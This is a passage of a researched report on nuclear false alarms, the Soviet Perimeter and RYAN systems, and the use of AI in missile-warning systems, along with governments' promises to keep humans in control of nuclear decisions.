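Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to confer with the defence minister and generals while they tracked the rocket. The briefcase, called the Cheget, is a communications terminal through which the president can authorise a launch. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects sharply different views of the episode. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote that he believed senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian defence ministry research institute, saw no danger.

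Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gives an account that falls between these. He says the alarm automatically activated the system all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase, but officers assessed the situation within minutes, and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. If Sokov is right, Forden exaggerates in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* by writing that Russian missile crews have twice come close to launching.

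Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, although in his 2005 memo, PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he wrote that it seemed to have travelled all the way up the chain of command. He now thinks it probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning army, and he finds it quite plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. Russian journalists suggested motives for such a show. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak, and the forces that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten.

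The claim that Yeltsin came close to launching is the weakest of these. Russian officers could see that no large attack was under way, and relations with the United States were fairly good. Russian planning also assumed that a serious crisis would come before any use of strategic nuclear weapons, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Russia has never released the details of that morning, so it is still unknown whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase.

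This uncertainty affects the models of accidental war. The one-in-three chance of a launch in Barrett and colleagues' model depends on counting 1995 as a case in which a leader considered launching. If the scene was staged, there are no such cases, and the same method raises the estimate to one in two because only the starting assumption is left.

### What the near misses prove

Every alarm on record ended peacefully, but this is weak evidence of a low risk, for the same reason that the years without an accidental war are. If each of eight serious alarms between 1960 and 1995 had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance of all eight passing safely. If each had a 1 per cent chance, that figure would have been 92 per cent. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. It is strong evidence against a very high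 risk, such as 50 per cent per alarm, because the chance of getting through all eight would then have been less than half a per cent.

The record also contains no real attacks. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time, so the record can't be used to judge how well people tell true warnings from false ones. It is also incomplete, because NORAD did not log its own computer errors until June 1980, and almost nothing is public about a Soviet accident with a training tape in the 1970s that Podvig mentions.

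Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, is the best-known advocate of the view that luck played a large part in the American cases, and Kimball takes the same view of the Cold War alarms in general. The 1983 alarm gives this view considerable support, because an officer who distrusted Oko's software was in charge of it that night in place of a sick colleague. On this view, a person at the console provides little protection unless they know how the machine fails, have independent evidence, and are willing to contradict the machine. Replacing the person with better software would not remove the luck, because Oko's computers had already made the first assessment and nobody had prepared them for those reflections.

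Others credit the safeguards. The Russian military said the 1995 alarm stopped where it should have, and Alexander Pikayev, an arms control specialist interviewed by PBS Frontline, thought the system had proved efficient. Podvig also gives most of the credit for 1983 to the layers above Petrov and to the Soviet plan to wait for explosions. If they are right, a state could automate one console without much added risk, as long as the other layers still had their own evidence and nobody launched on a warning alone.

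The evidence fits the safeguards view somewhat better for 1995, when separate satellites contradicted the radar alarm. Whether the 1983 case fits that view depends on how the General Staff would have treated a confirmed warning, which only closed Russian files could show.

Simple tools could have helped in both cases. A program that calculated when the sun, a satellite and a missile field would line up could have warned Petrov to expect reflections. In 1995 the radar crews needed only a list of announced launches. Neither tool requires machine learning, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it. According to Chatham House, Russia and Norway still have no direct arrangement for sending launch notices like the one between Moscow and Washington.

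Specialists disagree about whether improving the warning system as a whole would make an accident less likely. Forden and colleagues argued in 2000 that it would, because good sensors can show a frightened leader that no attack is coming. By then so many Oko satellites had failed that the system could watch the American missile fields for at most seventeen hours a day. Their successors are now running short again. Podvig's project reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites.

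Podvig argues that repairing the Russian system would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch, because officers who know their equipment is poor will not rely on it for an irreversible decision. In CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, he applies the same reasoning to the United States, where operators trust their system so much that they would be unlikely to question a malfunction. American staff did question their displays in 1979 and 1980, but they had direct sensor data to compare them with.

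Both arguments can be right, because better sensors make it easier to disprove a false alarm but also make a leader more willing to act on an alarm that nobody has disproved. Which effect is larger depends on whether the state plans to launch on warning. Better sensors mostly reassure a state that will wait for explosions in any case. If a state plans to launch on warning, however, a long record without false alarms would remove the first of Petrov's reasons for doubt.

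## Automated retaliation and attack forecasting: Perimeter and RYAN

If a state waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first ones may kill everyone who can give the order. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union accepted this risk after a high-level commission in the late 1960s recommended that it absorb an attack before retaliating. Soviet engineers then had to build a command system that could transmit a launch order during a nuclear war. One part of it, Perimeter, could order retaliation after the leaders were dead. During the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also ran RYAN, a programme for forecasting an American attack.

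### How Perimeter worked

Most public information about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and officials. Their accounts differ in detail but agree on the main steps.

1. In a crisis, the leaders switched the system on. This was probably part of the preliminary command, which also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list instruments for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
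3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and there was no further sign of attack for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down, because somebody was presumably alive to give orders. This detail comes from a radio hobbyists' wiki, HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*.
4. If the lines were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
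5. If the officers went ahead, command rockets took off and sent the launch order by radio straight to the surviving missiles, bypassing the usual chain of command.

According to an account on the website Daily Kos (2009), the officers had the power to launch once they had confirmed that the switch was on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Podvig, however, writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom they had.

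The accounts disagree on where the bunker was. Daily Kos places it near a small town outside Moscow, but Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places it under the Ural Mountains. Bruce Blair, quoted in the blog post *doomsday now* (2009), described a command post inside Kosvinsky, a mountain in the Urals, as the critical link in the system because its very-low-frequency radio can reach distant forces through the granite.

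The command rockets worked in at least one test. On 13 November 1984 a command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Smith (2009) recounts in *The Dead Hand* that Western intelligence monitored the launch but did not find it remarkable. Perimeter went into service the following year.

### The version without officers

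Writers often use "Dead Hand" as another name for Perimeter, but the name also refers to a fully automatic version, in which a machine would have ordered the launch once the conditions were met. Podvig found Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode. The leaders would have turned it on during a "threatening period" and told the enemy they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and according to these documents the system never operated in that mode. Daily Kos also reports that Soviet planners drew up the automatic version and dropped it as too risky.

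The evidence against an automatic system is good but incomplete. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described Dead Hand in a 1990s interview as one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. His testimony appeared in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The documents are better evidence than memories of whether a system ever operated, since people could easily have later described an idea that engineers had worked out in detail as a working system.

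Perimeter's present condition is unclear. In a magazine article, Thompson (2009) reported that it was still armed, although Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine". ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) said only that it could still exist, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are no more definite. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures have probably stayed the same since Soviet times but may differ in some respects.

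### Whether Perimeter made false alarms less dangerous

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer and specialist in nuclear command, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant "to avoid a tragic mistake". A leader who received an ambiguous radar warning could turn the system on and wait. If the radar had detected a flock of geese, no explosion would follow and nobody would launch anything. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another Soviet source from Thompson's article, Zheleznyakov, who said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might launch too early.

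The reasoning is sound. Leaders have to decide quickly whether to launch partly because they may soon be dead, and Perimeter removed that reason to hurry. It also had a safer default than Winnefeld's delayed order. That order would go ahead unless somebody cancelled it, whereas Perimeter would launch only after explosions on Soviet soil and a further decision by the officers.

But the Soviet Union had other reasons to wait, and most of them, such as its poor sensors, were older than Perimeter. Podvig adds that American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and that Soviet forces needed to hit relatively few targets in retaliation. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter therefore probably reinforced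 an existing policy of waiting. Perimeter was not yet in service when Petrov's computers reported five missiles in September 1983, so it cannot explain why that alarm ended safely.

Russia has kept the option of launching on warning despite having Perimeter. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects these statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that assured retaliation makes a quick launch unnecessary.

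Secrecy was a more serious weakness. Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders in secret, but it could deter an attack on them only if the Americans knew about it. Podvig finds that the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command system to the United States. As a result, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, writing five years after Perimeter went into service, saw no evidence that launch authority had passed to the General Staff or the missile commanders. In its secret review, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990, declassified in 2015), the board judged that if the leadership failed to authorise a launch, the Soviet arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". Parts of the review are still secret, so the board may have known more. But an American planner who believed the board's judgement would have had a reason to strike Moscow first, which is the attack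 Perimeter was meant to deter.

False readings seem less likely than with a warning satellite, because seismic sensors do not respond to sunlight reflected off clouds. But the conditions on the checklist can share a cause. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could trigger the sensors and cut the lines to the leadership at the same moment. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. If those leaders were dead, the duty officers would have had to make that judgement themselves. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war, alongside a false alarm from an early warning system and the escalation of a regional conflict. There is no public record of such a false indication, and the danger would exist only while the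 system was switched on, which would be during a crisis.

The officers could be a safeguard or a weakness. Unlike a computer, they could refuse to launch, and they did not have to decide before incoming missiles landed. But they would take over only when there was nobody left to call, whereas Petrov could telephone superiors who had their own evidence. Soviet designers of the command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target covered launches that broke the rules, but not launches by officers who followed the rules correctly on the basis of false readings.

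### How RYAN forecast an attack

RYAN takes its name from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB announced it at a closed conference in May 1981, and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls it the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. It was meant to provide strategic warning, and it combined a computer model of the balance of power with a worldwide watch for signs of attack.

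The most detailed description of the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which drew on secret sources. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. About 200 employees updated its data. The model held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The program combined them into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

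| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results once a month. The board suspected that a number would appeal to Politburo members because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

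RYAN's score measured Soviet weakness. It served as a forecast of attack only on the assumption that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Nobody could use the model to test that assumption, because it was part of the design. A fall in Soviet economic output would therefore have moved the score closer to a warning of war even if nothing had changed in Washington. The model may well have been right about the balance of power. Similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. The mistake was about American intentions, so more accurate data or a faster computer would not have corrected it.

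The other half of RYAN was the search for signs that an attack was being prepared. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists these signs. Some are sensible, such as moving nuclear weapons out of storage or sending missile submarines to sea in a hurry. Others include an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving receptions early, and former presidents arriving in Washington.

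By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators. Suppose each had an independent 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given week for an innocent reason. About three would appear in an average week, and about one week in nineteen would have none. In practice the indicators were not independent, because in any foreign crisis officials would work late, cancel their holidays and fill the car park. Twenty indicators appearing together might therefore be little better evidence of a nuclear attack than one.

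The catalogue could also miss a real attack. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, raised both problems in East Berlin in August 1984. Markus Wolf ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the large number of measures the West might take. But about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so the West could decide to attack without taking most of the listed measures.

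It is doubtful whether the agents' reports ever went through a working computer system. Shapkin described real-time computer analysis of the reports as something the KGB still planned to acquire, and warned that such projects could fail if nobody solved the software problems first. In *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a study of the Stasi's files, the retired CIA officer Benjamin Fischer finds no sign that the two services ranked the indicators or weighted them numerically. The files also mention software problems that the services apparently never solved. Fischer's finding seems to contradict the 40,000 weighted items in the American account, but the two sources may describe different things. The defector Oleg Gordievsky also reported a large computer model of the balance of power, which he placed in the defence ministry. Most likely, the model existed and produced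 its scores, while people assessed the agents' reports largely by hand.

### How the forecast could feed on fear

Gordievsky, who served in the KGB's London office while spying for Britain, called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow instructed officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

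The instructions made this worse. A telegram of February 1983 told the London office to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack, so an officer who reported nothing could seem to have failed. According to Wolf's note, officers abroad received only tasks derived from the catalogue, not the catalogue itself, partly to protect its secrecy. An officer could therefore report a full car park without knowing how headquarters would interpret it, and headquarters could count it, unaware that the officer thought it meaningless.

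Contrary evidence did not help much either. The KGB and the Stasi had good sources inside NATO headquarters, which showed that NATO designed its crisis procedures to warn of a Soviet attack. Fischer found that the two services declared that NATO could also use the procedures to attack. The catalogue also counted Western press statements about Soviet aggressiveness as a sign of war. If Soviet forces raised their readiness out of fear and Western newspapers reported it with alarm, the reports would have confirmed the fear.

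The most famous test came in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams to KGB offices that reported a nonexistent alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

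Historians disagree about how much RYAN contributed to the crisis. The National Security Archive, which fought for twelve years to have the board's review released, considers the review the strongest evidence that the danger was real. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), which also uses the Stasi files, argues that the usual view of RYAN as central to the crisis is probably wrong. The dates partly support this doubt, since the KGB set up its RYAN division only in July 1984 and the East Germans did not start collecting in earnest until 1985.

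The leaders also seem to have been less frightened in private than RYAN's instructions implied. Yuri Andropov, who launched the programme as head of the KGB, told the East German security minister in May 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later dismissed RYAN as a series of routine reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The American board found no evidence that the Politburo based contingency plans on the computer model, and called the model's influence unclear.

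Fear clearly came first, since it was the reason for creating RYAN. RYAN plausibly increased that fear, and the instructions show how it could have done so, but the evidence that it did comes mainly from Gordievsky. The Soviet files that might settle the question are closed. RYAN was an early case of automated strategic warning, and it is better evidence of how such a system can go wrong than of how leaders respond to one.

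American analysts made the opposite mistake in 1984, when they stated with great confidence in two intelligence estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated the Soviet leaders' statements as propaganda. The advisory board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. It recommended giving American leaders several possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an assessment of the harm from wrongly rejecting it. A forecasting program could present its results in the same way, which would give a leader far more information than a score of 45.

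### The American "dead hand" proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019) that the United States needed its own automated retaliation system to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Lowther and McGiffin have repeated the proposal since. They reasoned that decision time was shrinking, and that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could cripple American NC3 before a president could respond. If retaliation were certain even then, an enemy would have less reason to attack.

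Few specialists accept this remedy. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including those relatively hopeful about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use. An automated system might fail, as the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX did before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. It might also act too fast for anyone to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, and although the market recovered, a nuclear strike could not be reversed. Hackers might also trigger a launch, or prevent one after a real attack.

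Perimeter is a weak precedent for a system meant to cope with short warning, because it waited for explosions and then left the decision to officers. An American system that fired within minutes of a warning would have to rely on the same kinds of sensors and computers that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. Waiting for explosions would avoid that danger, but the speed of the attack would matter much less. The remaining problem would be getting a valid order to the submarines. Winnefeld's delayed order and sturdier communications both address that problem without automating the decision.

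### Threats that a computer would carry out

Automation may also attract governments because it could make their nuclear threats more credible. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless it were programmed otherwise. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

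Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* with two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament. Participants read that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI launches automatically if its early warning system detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has issued the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

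Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support intervening. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by accident even if NATO did not intervene.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
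| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | higher | no difference (about 39% in both) |
| Support for intervening | lower | lower, but could be chance | about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental use | over 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed intervening under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would make the decision himself. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening in both versions. The second study used milder wording, which no longer stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. This may explain why the effect on support was less certain.

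It is puzzling that the members of parliament were less willing to intervene against the automated threat, since they thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation has direct support in the data. Because the sample of members of parliament was so small, each of them read both versions, in random order, whereas each member of the public read only one. Reading both may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

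The public samples therefore give fairly consistent evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, but more mixed evidence that it makes people back down. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also tests an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the ambiguous one. Among the public, the automated threat also increased support for military spending compared with the ambiguous threat, but not compared with the explicit threat that left Putin in charge.

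A real government would find it harder to get these results. It would have to convince its enemy that the system was switched on and that nobody would switch it off at the last moment, whereas the scenario told participants this. It would also have to accept the risk that made the public nervous. The imagined system fires on a warning alone, without waiting for explosions, so a false alarm during the crisis could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Schwartz and Horowitz advise against building such systems but point out that fear of an accident may make the other side give way. A leader who wanted to exploit that fear would have a reason to leave out the human check that Soviet planners kept in Perimeter.

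## What AI does in warning systems now, and what governments have promised

American missile warning already uses AI, if the term includes software that follows rules written by people. Participants in a February 2025 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists gave the example of software that merges data from several command centres. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning too, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots.

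This loose use of "AI" helps explain why published accounts seem to contradict each other. *ChatNC3*, a January 2025 Breaking Defense article, describes nuclear command and control as off limits to AI while the military tried it in many other jobs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries racing to add AI to nuclear command and control, but names no programme. There is no good public evidence that any country relies on a neural network to judge whether a nuclear attack is real, although secrecy could easily hide such a system.

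### American programmes

Old equipment has slowed the spread of AI in American NC3. Some systems used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense, and staff may still type in data or read it over secure telephones. Workshop participants thought much of the system was too old to run modern AI, which gives the government some time to decide where AI belongs before contractors install it. They knew of no official guidance for that decision.

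In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) puts the cost of modernising American nuclear forces at $1.7 trillion over thirty years and expects AI to have a major role. Most of that money is for missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads. The Space Force is also replacing its infrared warning satellites and adding many smaller ones in low orbits that can track a missile after its engines burn out. More satellites produce more data to sort, which is the practical case for better software.

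| Software | Purpose | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based data fusion | Merge warning data from several command centres | In service |
| Northrop Grumman's machine-learning software | Reduce false missile tracks | In development in 2024, later status unclear |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Turn sensor data and intelligence into scored alerts | The Pentagon asked for bids in September 2026 |
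| AI advice during a nuclear crisis | Help leaders assess a warning or compare responses | Proposed |

The Northrop Grumman software is the closest of these to a classifier for missile warning. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes what it could do "if successful", and doesn't say how many false tracks it removes or how many real missiles it misses. Without both figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the software is better at distinguishing missiles from false tracks or only reduces false alarms by missing more missiles.

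The workshop participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, at least for rule-based software. They saw more danger in war planning, targeting and advice to leaders. But they also suggested judging a use by whether people have time to check the software's output before acting on it, which is a more useful test. Tactical warning is a high-stakes use by that test, because a president may have to decide before radar can confirm a satellite warning.

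### The five-second limit

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a tool to identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The tool, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The office wants it to process 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes.

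The tool would produce alerts with confidence scores. Under the request, an analyst could take part in each decision, a person could supervise and step in if necessary, or the alerts could feed automated workflows. The tool would also connect directly to other machines to drive automated command and control.

The three-second limit in the request suits missile defence much better than decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which the requested system would not make. A long-range missile travels at about seven kilometres a second, so it moves some twenty kilometres in three seconds, which matters to a crew aiming an interceptor. For a president with ten minutes to decide, three seconds is half a per cent of the time available.

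The five-second limit covers only the time from the arrival of data to the display of a result, so it does not mean that the Pentagon expects to assess an attack that quickly. Most of the time needed to assess a nuclear warning is spent waiting for radars, telephoning sensor sites and comparing what different centres can see. If computers now took thirty seconds to process the data and display a result, the new tool would save twenty-five seconds.

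The request still bears on nuclear warning because the same satellites watch for regional missiles and for attacks on North America. An alert from a missile-defence tool could therefore shape what nuclear commanders believe even if nobody connected the tool to NC3. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, makes a more general version of this argument in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He thinks the greatest danger may come from software that changes what commanders believe and how fast they act, rather than from software with authority over the weapons.

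Two features of the specification add to this concern. The tool would mix intelligence reports with sensor data, which could lead a commander to count the same crisis twice. The specification also gives contractors a firm target for speed but a vague one for accuracy. Bidders must show "significant" improvements in both over existing systems, but Peck reports a maximum delay and no maximum rate of false alarms.

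Some American work aims to stop missiles before they are fired. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, argues that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. Army and Navy chiefs used the phrase in a 2014 memo about missile defence. The article is alarmed in tone and bases its argument partly on the use of AI in conventional attacks on Iran, so it is better evidence of military interest than of a working system for forecasting nuclear attack. Like RYAN, such a system would have no real attacks to learn from. Its mistakes could be more dangerous than RYAN's, because its forecasts would come with a list of targets to hit first.

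### Russia and China

Russia's satellites are the weakest part of its warning network, and the three or so that still worked in March 2025 may be too few to watch the American missile fields all day. A ring of modern Voronezh radars covers the approaches to Russia, but Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir, in the south, in May 2024. When no satellite is in position, Russian officers have to wait for the radars to detect a missile, which happens minutes later, and faster software cannot remove that delay.

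China is expanding its early warning network. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power describes infrared satellites that can reportedly detect a long-range missile within ninety seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China also has large radars that could confirm the alert. The Pentagon says China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", which amounts to launch on warning. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build its warning system.

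These are a rival's estimates of what the Chinese equipment can do, and they do not show what Chinese leaders would do after an alert. But if the Pentagon is right, those leaders will face a deadline much like the American president's. A launch on a false alarm would also break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, even though everyone involved would think they were retaliating.

Even less is known about AI in China's or Russia's warning network. Chinese officials have shown interest in AI decision support, but this does not establish that China has put any into service. For Russia, the public evidence is mostly general statements about modernisation. Workshop participants worried that governments would assume the worst where information is missing, for example that a rival had set its warning system to trigger a launch automatically.

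### What the promises cover

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France have used almost the same words to promise human control and involvement. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

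In the defence act for 2025, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The policy covers how an order is handled but not the warning that leads to it. A 2023 bill would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

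The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) has the widest wording. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including warning systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they will do this. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

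| Promise or demand | Operative words | Covers the launch decision or order? | Covers warning software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | "informing and executing" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Britain and France | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" | Yes, in carrying out an order | No |
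| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Yes | Yes, but not binding |

The narrow wording requires little. If Carter had believed the false alarm of 3 June 1980 and ordered a launch, a human would still have controlled the decision. The same would be true if a president launched because a neural network estimated a 99 per cent chance of attack. Even Perimeter would have met the Biden and Xi wording, because the officers in the bunker had to approve the launch.

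The word "informing" strengthens the American, British and French promises, since a warning informs a decision more directly than anything else. But the promises do not define "critical", and they require a person to be involved without requiring that the person be able to check anything. If a fused alert opened an emergency conference by itself, that would arguably break a promise to keep people involved in informing the president. But the promise would probably be kept if an officer first pressed "accept" after five seconds, with no access to the sensor data.

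Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which is the equipment and software that make this possible. The agreement between Biden and Xi protects that authority but does not cover NC3. A promise about NC3 would need technical provisions, such as a right for warning staff to see each sensor's report separately, or a minimum number of sources that do not pass through the same program.

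The narrow promises still have some value because they reject the fully automatic retaliation that Soviet planners considered and that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, and because they give governments an agreed starting point. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting a machine decide to launch, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The existing statements are not backed by inspections, and a later leader could withdraw them.

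### Agreements and refusals in 2025 and 2026

Workshop participants said that four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements on human control. Higgins names the United States, France, Britain and China, but not Russia. Yet none of the four voted for the UN resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and that the United States and Russia voted against it. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the vote in the full Assembly was 118 to 9, and the nuclear-weapon states all opposed the resolution or abstained.

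The resolution covers the whole nuclear command system and asks states to publish how they run it, which is much more than the four governments had promised. Their votes therefore do not prove that they want machines to control nuclear weapons. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. That objection may also explain the vote on nuclear command, but Klare reports no separate explanation for it.

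Wider arms control was also failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. They did agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

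Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his statement, which does not mention nuclear weapons. If his account is accurate, the new understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional operations, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". Like the 2024 understanding, it does not cover the information on which the human acts.

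On 4 December, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported. None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so the call puts pressure on the nuclear-armed states but does not change their procedures.

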